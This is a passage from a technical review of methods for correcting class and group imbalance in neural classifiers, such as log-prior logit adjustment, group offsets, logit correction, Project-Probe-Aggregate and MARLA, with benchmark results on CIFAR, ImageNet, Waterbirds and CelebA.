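They then used four image datasets: iNaturalist, long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same hundredfold imbalance as in the LDAM tests, and a long-tailed ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class. They trained a ResNet-32 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on the others. The table shows balanced errors in percent, averaged over five runs.

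| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.16 | 61.64 | 53.11 | 38.66 |
| Weight normalisation, τ = 1 | 24.02 | 58.89 | 52.00 | 48.05 |
| Weight normalisation, best τ | 21.50 | 58.76 | 49.37 | 34.10 |
| Offset after training, τ = 1 | 22.60 | 58.24 | 49.66 | 33.98 |
| Offset after training, best τ | 19.08 | 57.90 | 49.56 | 33.80 |
| Offset in the loss, τ = 1 | 22.33 | 56.11 | 48.89 | 33.64 |

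Weight normalisation is an alternative correction that divides each class's logit by a power of the length of that class's weight vector in the last layer. It relies on rare classes having shorter vectors. Menon and colleagues found this pattern with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but not with Adam, another common optimiser. Division also cannot raise a rare class's negative logit above another class's positive one.

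The rows marked "best τ" use the best possible value of the parameter, so they overstate what a user could expect from tuning on separate data. With τ fixed at 1, the offset lowers error on every dataset, by 3.4 to 4.7 points when applied after training and by 4.2 to 5.5 points when applied in the loss. Its advantage over weight normalisation is less consistent. With each at its best τ, weight normalisation is slightly ahead of the post-training offset on ImageNet, and it beats the adjusted loss on CIFAR-10. Tuning τ greatly reduces error on CIFAR-10, from 22.60 to 19.08, as one would expect if that network's probabilities were badly calibrated, but it makes little difference on the other datasets.

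The results also held when half the classes were large and half small. On CIFAR-10, standard training had an error of 36.54%, the offset after training 28.66% and the adjusted loss 27.57%. On CIFAR-100, the same three methods had errors of 60.23%, 55.82% and 55.52%, and weight normalisation did slightly better at 55.19%. In all these tests the gains came mainly from rare classes. In their slides, Menon and colleagues describe a small sacrifice in accuracy on the common ones.

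For three of the four datasets, Menon and colleagues copied the LDAM results from Cao and colleagues, whose standard networks had higher errors than theirs. LDAM's disadvantage could therefore have been partly due to training. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong removed this doubt by running all the methods themselves. With a hundredfold imbalance, they obtained these balanced errors, converted here from sums over classes to percentages:

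| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2 | 61.5 | 53.5 |
| Loss weighting | 28.0 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| LDAM | 26.6 | 60.4 | 52.0 |
| Log-prior offset, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 56.2 | 51.4 |

The CIFAR figures for the offset agree with the original ones to within about 0.1 points. Loss weighting, although consistent, did worse than no correction. Cortes and colleagues also replaced the logarithm in the cross-entropy with other functions of the predicted probability. Each function requires its own multiple of log π_y to stay consistent, so the plain log-prior is the right offset for cross-entropy but not for every loss. With a tuned choice of function, the errors fell further, to 20.7%, 53.7% and 50.4%.

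How much the offset lowers ordinary accuracy depends on the test data. In *Balancing the Scales*, Cortes and colleagues kept the test data as imbalanced as the training data. On CIFAR-100, balanced softmax, which is another name for the log-prior loss with τ = 1, lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 65.4%. Choosing τ by cross-validation instead gave 70.2%. A user who cares about average error on data like the training data has no reason to apply the full offset.

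### When the model is restricted

Fisher consistency assumes a model that can represent any function. In *Improved Balanced Classification*, Cortes and colleagues constructed a case in which the log-prior loss fails with a linear model. The first coordinate, x₁, is uniform between 0 and 1. The second, x₂, is normally distributed with standard deviation x₁, and its mean is x₁ for the rare class and −x₁ for the common class. The rare class has a prior of 1/8. The best boundary for balanced error is the line x₂ = 0, which a linear model can represent. Yet among linear models with weight vectors of length 100, the one that minimises the log-prior loss has a boundary that is not parallel to this line.

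This is because the true log-odds contain the nonlinear term 2x₂/x₁, which a linear model can only approximate, and the data determine which approximation it learns. The offset changes the logits but leaves seven-eighths of the data in the common class, so that class has more influence on the fit. Loss weighting gives the classes equal influence, and because they are mirror images of each other, the best boundary is then the line between them.

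Cortes and colleagues also proved a positive result for models that can produce any set of logits at each input. Let t be the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum, and let π_min be the smallest prior. If the model family can reach the lowest possible loss, the excess error, summed over the classes, is at most

√(2t)/π_min for the log-prior loss, and √(2t)/√π_min for loss weighting

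With a smallest prior of 5%, the factor multiplying √(2t) is 20 for the offset and 4.5 for weighting. These factors are not directly comparable, because t is a different quantity in each bound. Weighting multiplies the loss on a rare example by 1/π_y, so the same failure on rare examples gives a larger t, which can cancel the advantage of the smaller factor. For models that cannot reach the lowest loss, the bounds also contain terms for the shortfall, and the guarantee may be weak. The bounds also do not predict the experimental results, in which plain loss weighting did worse than the offset on all three datasets.

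### When the data are limited

With unlimited data, logits on the training set have the same distribution as logits on new data. Lyu and colleagues show how this fails for linear classifiers when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. On new data, the logits of each class follow a bell curve. On separable training data, they follow the same curve with one tail cut off, because training moves every example that would have been misclassified or too close to the boundary up to the margin. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, training moved more than half of the rare class in this way. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in images, film reviews and cell data. Training logits can therefore indicate equal confidence in both classes even when the model is much less reliable on the rare one.

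The log class frequencies may then be the wrong values to subtract. *Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) estimates the prior that a network has learned by averaging its predicted probabilities over the training images, and subtracts the logarithm of that prior after training. On CIFAR-100 with a 200-fold imbalance, the learned prior favoured the common classes more than their frequencies did. The table gives accuracy in percent on balanced test sets.

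| Correction after standard training | CIFAR-10, 100-fold | CIFAR-10, 200-fold | CIFAR-100, 100-fold | CIFAR-100, 200-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.31 | 77.02 | 47.58 | 43.39 |
| Class frequencies | 83.82 | 78.29 | 52.93 | 48.68 |
| Learned prior | 84.14 | 79.43 | 53.42 | 49.61 |

The frequencies provide most of the gain in three of the four columns and about half in the other. Some bias also remains after training with the adjusted loss. When Bhat and colleagues removed it from a network they had fine-tuned with that loss, accuracy rose from 80.75% to 85.77% on the 200-fold CIFAR-10, but by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. This does not correct the same bias twice, because they subtract only the bias that they still measure. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) learns a correction that varies with the input's features, rather than using one fixed number per class.

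### Pretrained models and unknown priors

Many classifiers now start from a model pretrained on a much larger dataset. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million image-text pairs and labels an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Researchers routinely use the log-prior loss when they fine-tune such models on imbalanced data. *CUE* (2026) extends the loss to binary cross-entropy, so that an image can have several labels. *TAP* (2026) uses it in diffusion language models, so that frequent decisions to answer or wait do not crowd out rare ones to ask for clarification or treat a request as unsafe.

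But a pretrained model is already biased toward some classes, and the class frequencies in the new dataset don't capture this bias. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, tested CLIP without fine-tuning on a long-tailed set of scene photographs. CLIP correctly classified 45.5% of images from the classes with the fewest training examples and 36.6% from those with the most. Fine-tuning with the log-prior loss largely removed the bias due to the new dataset, but not the bias from pretraining. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also notes that the adjusted loss alone is not enough when training starts from CLIP.

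Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment*, estimate the unknown pretraining prior from the model's behaviour. The version that Chen and colleagues tested searches for the prior whose removal gives the lowest validation loss. It subtracts this prior from the original model's logits and the new dataset's prior from the fine-tuned model's logits, then adds the two sets of logits together. On the long-tailed ImageNet, accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 77.1% for the fine-tuned model with only its own offset. Combining two models often helps anyway, so the second offset may not have caused this small gain. When Chen and colleagues put both priors into the training loss instead, accuracy was again 77.1%.

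Removing a preference of this kind may not always be right. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why CLIP may predict a class less often than others. CLIP may respond poorly to the class's name, as with an aircraft variant listed without its manufacturer, or the class may really be rare in the new data. Both look like a single offset per class, but one should remove only the first. Its method compares the images with both explanations before choosing. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a more cautious correction for models that choose among listed options. It divides out the model's average preference raised to the power 0.75 (τ = 0.75), and warns that this lowers accuracy when the true answers are very unevenly distributed. A fixed offset also becomes outdated if the priors change during use, a limitation that *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning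 with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) tries to address.

High accuracy with CLIP is also weak evidence for the offset. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) argues that CLIP has already seen plenty of examples of the classes that are rare in these benchmarks. It describes CLIP's training data as balanced. Chen and colleagues dispute this, but the objection holds even for imbalanced data if those classes were common enough in pretraining.

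### When the examples within a class change

The last premise is that P(x | y) stays the same, so that new members of a class look like the training members. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, found that heavy fine-tuning can make this premise fail for the network's features. They trained CLIP with the log-prior loss. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 72.9% accuracy on long-tailed ImageNet, while training only a new classifier on fixed features gave 73.5%. On long-tailed scene photographs, the accuracies were 46.4% and 48.5%. Full fine-tuning improved the common classes but harmed the rare ones, because the features of their few training images no longer matched those of new images. The new photographs came from the same kinds of scenes as the training photographs, so the mismatch is another effect of limited data. Fine-tuning only 0.1% to 2% of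 the model's weights avoided most of the harm.

In Waterbirds, the mix of backgrounds within each class differs between the training and test sets, so P(x | y) differs too. The log-prior offset raises the waterbird logit by log(0.768/0.232) = 1.20 relative to the landbird logit on every image. This helps waterbirds on land a little, but it increases the error on landbirds on water, the other rare group, because standard training already favours waterbirds on water backgrounds.

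## From class offsets to group offsets, with and without group labels

A class offset cannot help both rare groups in Waterbirds, because it shifts the waterbird logit by the same amount on both backgrounds. An offset that helps both has to raise that logit on land backgrounds and lower it on water backgrounds.

### The best rule for group-balanced error

Liu and colleagues derive such an offset much as Menon and colleagues derived theirs, but with groups in place of classes. Let P(x | y, a) be the probability of image x among the members of group (y, a), and let h(x) be the class that a classifier picks. With L classes and K attribute values, the group-balanced accuracy is

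(1/KL) Σ_x Σ_a P(x | h(x), a)

An image adds to a group's accuracy only if the classifier picks that group's class. The best choice for x is therefore the class with the largest Σ_a P(x | y, a). Bayes' rule turns this into quantities that a model can estimate:

P(x | y, a) = P(x) · P(y, a | x) / P(y, a)

As in the class version, P(x) drops out, which leaves Proposition 1 of Liu and colleagues:

h(x) = the class y with the largest Σ_a P(y, a | x) / P(y, a)

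The rule for balanced error also sums over attribute values, because P(x | y) = Σ_a P(a | y) P(x | y, a), but it weights each value by its share of the class. For waterbirds, it gives water backgrounds a weight of 95% and land backgrounds 5%, while the group rule weights the two equally.

If the image reveals its attribute value a_x, as a photograph with a visible background does, every other term in the sum is zero. With logits that give the true class probabilities, the rule becomes

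h(x) = the class y with the largest f_y(x) − log P(y, a_x)

This is the log-prior offset with the prior of the group in place of the prior of the class. In the training loss, the offset has the opposite sign:

ℓ(y, f(x)) = log[1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(f_k(x) − f_y(x) + log(P(k, a_x)/P(y, a_x)))]

The last term in the exponent is the margin the loss imposes. It depends only on the relative sizes of groups that share an attribute value, so the overall frequency of land backgrounds doesn't affect it. The offset can therefore equally be log P(y | a_x), the logarithm of the class's share among examples with that attribute value.

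### The numbers for Waterbirds

The required margin is ln(0.73/0.012), or about 4.1, for a waterbird on land and ln(0.22/0.038), or about 1.8, for a landbird on water. The common groups get the same numbers with a minus sign, so their loss can be low even when the correct logit is somewhat below the other one. The table shows the probability that a correct model of the training data must give "waterbird" before each rule predicts it.

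| Background | Standard training | Class offset | Group offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 50% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Water | 50% | 23% | 85% |

Suppose a model gives a bird on land a 5% probability of being a waterbird, which is a logit gap of −2.94. The class offset adds 1.20, and the prediction is still landbird. The group offset adds 4.1 and changes the prediction to waterbird. For a bird on water with an 80% probability of being a waterbird, the gap is +1.39. The class offset raises that probability. The group offset subtracts 1.8 and changes the prediction to landbird.

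Like the class offset, the group offset misclassifies many common examples to get a few rare ones right, because one waterbird on land counts as much as 61 landbirds on land. This lowers the group-balanced error but may not minimise the worst group's error, which can require different offsets.

### Why prediction needs no group label

With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the adjusted loss is lowest at

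f_y(x) = log P(y | x) − log P(y, a_x) + C(x)

where C(x) is the same for all classes. The correction depends on the background, but the background is part of the image, so the network can learn the corrected logits from the image alone. At prediction, one leaves out the offset and picks the class with the highest logit.

In Waterbirds, the network may not have to recognise the background. The images are composites, so the background is informative about the class only because of the group frequencies, which the offset already accounts for during training. The network then only has to learn how typical the bird itself looks of each class.

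Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, give a more formal version of this argument. They start from a model that predicts the class and the attribute together, and use log P(y | a) as the offset in the loss. The score for a pair (y, a) is then the product of exp(f_y(x)) and a factor that depends on the image and the attribute but not the class. The highest-scoring pair therefore contains the class with the highest f_y(x), whatever the attribute is. Predicting the pair correctly is at least as hard as predicting the class, so the accuracy on pairs is a lower bound on the group-balanced accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues prove that their loss maximises this bound.

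The proof assumes that the model can represent the true P(y | x, a) as a network output f_y(x) plus the offset. It can do so if the image changes the odds between any two classes by the same factor for every attribute value. It can also do so if the attribute can be determined from the image, because the network can then give each attribute value its own logits. Like the derivation of the class offset, the proof also assumes that new examples of a group look like its training examples.

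### When the image does not settle the attribute

Suppose a photograph is cropped so tightly that no background is visible, and the bird in it looks equally typical of both classes. The full sum in Proposition 1 gives a tie. A model from standard training gives "waterbird" a probability of 23%, which is its share of the training data. Applying the land offset after training, on a guess that the bird is on land, changes the 23% to 95%, and guessing water changes it to 5%. Both results are wrong because the one-term formula requires a probability that already accounts for the background, and the 23% does not.

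Putting the offset in the loss avoids this particular error if the true backgrounds are known in training. A logit gap of zero then fits the class frequencies on both backgrounds, and the network learns the tie. The loss can still fail if the hidden attribute changes what the visible evidence means. Suppose that a certain kind of blurred image accounts for the following numbers per thousand members of each group:

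| | On land | On water | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Landbirds | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The best prediction for group-balanced error is waterbird, because 4 is more than 3. But the network cannot tell the backgrounds apart in these images, so it must use one logit gap for both. With the Waterbirds group shares, the adjusted loss is lowest at a gap of about −0.2, so the network predicts landbird. The evidence favours waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, but the water images influence the fit more because their class sizes are less unequal.

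The group offset in the loss is an approximation when the group cannot be reliably inferred from the input, even if the group labels are perfect. Photographs usually show their backgrounds, but a medical record may contain little information about a patient's race, and it may be unclear whom a short comment is about.

### Estimating the attribute with a biased network

Liu and colleagues designed logit correction for training data that lack attribute labels. The method estimates the attribute with a second, deliberately biased network, which trains alongside the main network on the same images and class labels.

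The biased network uses a generalised cross-entropy loss, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this loss multiplies each example's gradient by p^q. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues set q to 0.8, so an image with p = 0.9 keeps 92% of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 16%. The network keeps learning from images where the background matches the bird and largely ignores the exceptions, so its "waterbird" output comes to detect water.

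Liu and colleagues treat this output as an estimate of P(a | x) and take the most likely value as a_x. To estimate a group's prior, they average the outputs over the training images in its class and multiply by that class's share of the training data. They update the average with each training batch, as a moving average. Updating it only once per pass through the data worked significantly worse. They suspect this left the estimates out of date, because the biased network changes quickly early in training.

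Reading an attribute from a class output requires knowing which classes go with which attribute values. In Waterbirds, for example, each class has its own typical background. If two classes share a typical attribute value, Liu and colleagues add their outputs. If one class has several typical values, they use an existing method to create artificial attribute labels. They report reasonable results even when classes and attribute values do not match one to one as assumed.

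The offset cannot add variety to the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, so Liu and colleagues add Group MixUp. When the biased network's prediction differs from an image's label, they treat the image as a member of a rare group and blend it with a common-group image of the same class, giving the rare image at least half the weight. For example, they might overlay a waterbird on land with a fainter waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird". They blend the two group priors in the same proportions.

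An experiment on face photographs separates the effects of Group MixUp and the offset. The classes are young and old, the attribute is gender, and only 0.5% of the training images go against the usual pairing of young with female and old with male. Accuracy on these rare combinations was 56.9% with standard training, 63.2% with Group MixUp alone, 66.5% with the offset alone and 69.7% with both. Learning from Failure, an earlier method with the same two-network design but loss weighting instead of an offset, reached 62.2%. This is fairly direct evidence that offsets work better than loss weights, although it comes from one dataset.

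On Waterbirds and CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of logit correction was within a percentage point of that of group DRO. Group DRO, introduced by Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group and needs true group labels for every training example. On a set of coloured handwritten digits with 0.5% rare combinations, group-balanced accuracy was 71.3% for logit correction, 63.1% for group DRO and 35.2% for standard training.

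### Choosing a model without group labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues object that logit correction and similar methods still depend on group labels in the validation set. Developers use these labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training, which can matter as much as the training method. For standard training on Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% when group labels guided the choice of model and 72.6% when they did not. On CelebA, the figures were 77.8% and 47.2%. The results come from different experiments, so some of the difference may have other causes.

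Their own method also starts from a biased network, but trains it in advance. They use a self-supervised algorithm to train a network on the images without labels, teaching it to recognise altered versions of the same image. For Waterbirds, they use a network pretrained on ImageNet instead. They then freeze the network and fit a linear classifier to its features, using the ordinary class labels. It cannot easily memorise the exceptions, so it relies on whatever feature predicts the class for most images. In coloured digits with 1% exceptions, a linear classifier trained on these features was right on only 27% of a group-balanced test set when trained to recognise the digit, compared with 96% when trained to recognise the colour.

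The biased classifier's prediction then stands in for the attribute. Tsirigotis and colleagues count how often each true class occurs with each biased prediction and use the logarithm of the resulting conditional frequency as the offset:

η log P(y | biased prediction for x)

The factor η has the same role as τ in the class offset. A temperature setting also calibrates the biased classifier's probabilities before the counting. The final network starts from the same pretrained features, and training with the offset adjusts all of its weights.

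To select a model, they divide the validation images into cells by true class and biased prediction, and compute the accuracy in each cell. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they keep the model with the highest accuracy in its worst cell. On tasks with more classes, they average over the cells. The biased network must not have memorised its training data, because otherwise its predictions would equal the labels and the criterion would reduce to ordinary validation accuracy. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class has a typical kind of image noise, the correlation between this criterion and the true group-balanced accuracy was 0.82. With a biased network from ordinary supervised training it was 0.69, but the two confidence intervals overlap.

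Tsirigotis and colleagues also studied training with some groups missing entirely. They used photographs of a robot arm holding objects in six shapes and six colours, with each shape appearing in only some of the colours. Loss weighting by 1/P(y, a) is impossible here because a missing group has no examples to weight. The group offset for a missing group is minus infinity, so the loss never penalises the network for confusing a shape with one that does not occur in that colour. With three colours per shape, their method reached 80.5% group-balanced accuracy, compared with 47.7% for standard training, 46.0% for group DRO and 45.0% for logit correction without Group MixUp. But they attribute this gain to the self-supervised pretraining. The results differed greatly when they computed the offset from the true colours instead of the biased network's predictions, so that network had not identified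 the colours well.

### Groups from a pretrained model

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for pretrained models such as CLIP. It leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only linear classifiers on CLIP's image features. With the smaller of the paper's two main CLIP models, the final classifier has 4,096 trainable parameters, while the CLIP model has about 25.6 million parameters.

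The three parts of the name correspond to three steps:

- **Project.** CLIP turns each class name into a vector. Zhu and colleagues remove the directions of these vectors from the image features and train a biased classifier on what is left, with a class offset in the loss. Since the most direct evidence for "waterbird" is gone, the classifier relies more on the background.
- **Probe.** They divide each class into images that the biased classifier gets right and images that it gets wrong. A new linear classifier learns to predict these groups instead of the classes, with τ log P(g) added to the logit of each group g in the loss.
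- **Aggregate.** They add up the logits of the groups in each class. Because the classifier is linear, they can add the weights once and obtain an ordinary class classifier that never has to infer a group.

Zhu and colleagues' proof that the result is the optimal classifier for group-balanced error has a gap. The exact rule sums exp(h_g(x) − log P(g)) over the groups in a class, where h_g(x) is the logit for group g before correction. The proof drops the exponentials and sums h_g(x) − log P(g) instead. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the method multiplies terms that it should add.

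This can change the prediction. Suppose an image is equally typical of both landbird groups, but 8 times as typical of waterbirds on land and a tenth as typical of waterbirds on water. The exact rule compares 8 + 0.1 with 1 + 1 and picks waterbird, while the product rule compares 8 × 0.1 with 1 × 1 and picks landbird. The two rules agree if the evidence about the class and the evidence about the attribute are separate factors. Tsirigotis and colleagues rely on the same condition to use one set of logits for all attribute values. The condition is plausible for Waterbirds, where the birds and backgrounds come from different photographs, but less so for natural images.

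The offset matters a great deal in practice. Zhu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy with the smaller CLIP model on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs, with cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear classifier | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
| Projection, no group offset | 54.4 | 29.4 | 86.2 |
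| Group offset, no projection | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Group offset with true group labels | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

Projection added 21 points on CelebA but less than 3 on the other datasets. The best τ was between 0.9 and 1.2, close to the theoretical value of 1, and fixing it at 1 was at most 1.6 points worse. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. Zhu and colleagues chose their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the method still needs some group labels. They also warn that CLIP may know too little about some subjects, such as diseases in X-ray images, for its class-name vectors to be useful.

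### MARLA: a learned correction

The methods so far infer groups and then calculate an offset from their frequencies. MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation) skips both steps. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train a model in the standard way on 80% of the training data and use the other 20% to learn a correction to its logits.

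Let p_i be the probability that the model gives to the correct class of held-out example i. The example gets a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p_i)), where γ controls how strongly the weights favour misclassified examples. With γ = 7.5, one of the values tried on Waterbirds, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 400 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. The method then finds the k directions in the model's internal features along which the weighted examples vary most. If e(x) is the feature vector of input x and the columns of V are these k directions, the corrected logits are

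f(x) + AᵀVᵀe(x)

MARLA trains only the matrix A, which has one row per direction and one column per class. A starts at zero, so the initial predictions are those of the original model. Training minimises the weighted cross-entropy on the held-out examples.

Both methods add a term to the logits, but the log-prior offset is a fixed number for each group, set by a formula, while MARLA's correction depends on the features of each input and is fitted to data. If one of the k directions separates land from water, the correction can raise the waterbird logit on land and lower it on water, much as the group offset does. However, the size of the change isn't tied to the group frequencies, and there is no proof that the result minimises group-balanced error. The correction also remains part of the model at prediction. In effect, MARLA is a restricted form of loss weighting applied to the last layer.

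The restriction seems important. When Gourabathina and colleagues retrained the whole last layer instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds, and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. In artificial data with a known number of problem directions, worst-group accuracy recovered only when k was at least equal to that number. Choosing directions without the weights did not help at any k.

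The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for all four methods, next to the result for standard training from the same paper. "Validation" means the researchers used true group labels to choose settings.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, method | CelebA, standard | CelebA, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit correction | Validation | 62.9 | 90.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 |
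| Tsirigotis and colleagues | None | 72.6 | 86.1 | 47.2 | 86.5 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate, smaller CLIP | Validation | 7.9 | 84.3 | 11.9 | 91.1 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate, larger CLIP | Validation | 65.9 | 87.2 | 28.3 | 90.4 |
| MARLA | None | 69.1 | 90.1 | 57.6 | 82.8 |
| MARLA | Validation | 69.1 | 90.7 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

These figures show that each method removes most of the gap that standard training leaves, and two can do so without any group labels. The starting models differ too much to rank the methods by these figures. MARLA's gain also depends on the model. With two larger image networks on Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 9 to 10 points, to about 80%.

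### Are the inferred groups the right ones?

The main objection to working without group labels is that the inferred groups may not be the groups people care about. A biased network can make mistakes because the background is unusual, but also because the bird is half hidden or the label is wrong. The proof for the group offset applies to any division into groups, so it does not establish that any particular division is useful. If the inferred rare group consisted mainly of mislabelled images, the offset would train the network to favour the wrong labels by a large margin.

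MARLA has a similar weakness, because its weights also depend on what the model gets wrong. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, Gourabathina and colleagues tried values of γ from 500 to 5,000. At γ = 1,000, two comments whose correct-class probabilities differ by 0.01 get weights that differ by a factor of about 22,000. The comments that the model gets most confidently wrong therefore get nearly all the weight, and some of these may be mislabelled. Gourabathina and colleagues list noisy labels among the method's limitations.

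Inferred groups are quite inaccurate even on Waterbirds. Zhu and colleagues checked how well several methods identify the 56 waterbirds on land. Their own method found 45, but these made up only 44% of the images it placed in the rare group. Just Train Twice, an earlier method that gives extra weight to the examples a first model misclassifies, found 44, and 24% of its selection was correct. A method based on the mistakes of CLIP without further training found 26, and 16% of its selection was correct.

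This inaccuracy did surprisingly little harm. In tests of Project-Probe-Aggregate, true group labels improved on the inferred ones by 2.5 points on Waterbirds and by half a point or less on CelebA and MetaShift. Tsirigotis and colleagues also found small differences between the two on CelebA and on their noisy version of CIFAR-10. Worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as Zhu and colleagues replaced fewer than 10% of the inferred labels with random ones.

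But these benchmarks make the attribute easier to infer because the annotated attribute is also the most obvious shortcut, and in Waterbirds the researchers put it there on purpose. A network that relies on the most obvious shortcut will therefore find the right attribute. In data with several shortcuts, it may find one that nobody is concerned about. The robot-arm experiment shows that the inference can fail even with a single known attribute.

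More informative tests use groups that nobody built into the data as a shortcut. Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, ran such a test on five text collections, with subgroups such as the community that a hateful post targets or the disaster that a tweet is about. Their method changes the training data, not the logits. It clusters texts by meaning and by the model's current predictions, finds classes that are too rare within a cluster, and has a language model write more examples of them. It doesn't use the annotated subgroups in training or model selection. On all five collections, it still performed better on the worst annotated subgroup than every method they compared it with, though its lead over the best competitor was small, between 0.3 and 1.5 points.

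In the same comparison, error-based groups worked poorly on the collection of hateful posts. Just Train Twice, which relies on them, had a worst-group accuracy of 52.0%, the lowest of all the methods. Focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples without dividing the data into groups, reached 54.3%.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested cases in which developers know about some groups but not others. On CivilComments, they chose settings using only one identity, then measured the worst result over eight identities. When the known group was comments that mention LGBTQ people, worst-group accuracy was 66.8% for MARLA and 48.0% for standard training. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of nine such cases across four datasets, but other methods did better on the chest X-rays.

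They also used hospital records from GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related conditions). The task is to predict death in hospital. Without group labels, worst-group accuracy was 93.3% for standard training, 67.2% for Just Train Twice and 94.2% for MARLA. These accuracies are calculated over survivors and deaths together within each group of patients, and only about 4% of the patients died, so a model can score well while missing most deaths. The low score for Just Train Twice therefore does not by itself show that inferring groups from errors did serious damage. In a supplementary evaluation, the standard model recognised just 2.3% of the deaths, and its worst-group accuracy was 1.3% when groups were defined by outcome as well as age and sex.

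On that stricter measure, MARLA reached 72.2%, which would be a very large improvement, but its supplementary figures are inconsistent. It recognised 78.1% of deaths and 91.3% of survivors, which implies a balanced accuracy of 84.7%, but the reported value is 77.1%. The results for MIMIC-IV, a set of American hospital records, are more modest and closer to consistent. Accuracy on the worst combination of outcome, race and gender rose from 36.2% to 47.1%. Race and gender were not among the model's inputs, and a patient's record may not have been enough to determine them.

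The researchers who proposed the methods ran all of these tests and chose the datasets and competing methods. The results suggest that inferred groups often overlap enough with the annotated ones to be useful, but we can't predict from them whether this will be true for a new dataset. The most direct way to check is to use a small validation set with true group labels.

Recorded group labels have a related problem, because the list of groups may be incomplete. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group whose omission from group DRO makes the method no better than standard training or allows a solution that is worse for that group. They also constructed data in which a shortcut that works for the known groups is misleading for an unlabelled one. With one known group and an unlabelled group 30% of its size, accuracy on the unlabelled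 group was 85.1% with standard training, 44.8% with group DRO and 86.9% with MARLA. They designed the data to produce this conflict, so the results can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in practice.

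## Why additive offsets fade in models that fit the training data perfectly

The derivation of the group offset assumes unlimited data, but a large network with a few thousand training images can classify all of them correctly and then keep training. If it trains long enough, both offsets and loss weights lose their influence on the decision boundary. Researchers first noticed this with loss weights.

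### Loss weights that wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 5,000 of each. They reduced the loss on one class by factors of up to 256 and trained for 1,000 epochs. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs early in training, but had no clear relation to that number by the end. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The weights clearly mattered little, although the 82% is based on majority votes over nine networks, which removes some of the randomness.

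Cats and dogs are distinct, so a good classifier may have no ambiguous images to trade off between the classes. To test whether this explained the weights' small effect, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. The network could still fit every label, and the weights still had almost no effect. In another test, they removed part of one class and used weights to compensate. The network predicted the smaller class less often, and the weights did not correct this.

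The effect of the importance weights faded slowly. When the language model BERT was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, preserved part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also kept some effect after 1,000 epochs, but lost it without the normalisation. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found an early effect that faded.

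For groups, the clearest evidence comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They weighted each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training data and varied model size. On CelebA, their narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. Wider networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on random combinations of a pretrained network's features. With 90 combinations, the worst-group test error was 26.6%. Among models large enough to fit all the training data, the lowest was 42.4%. Average error fell as models grew on both datasets.

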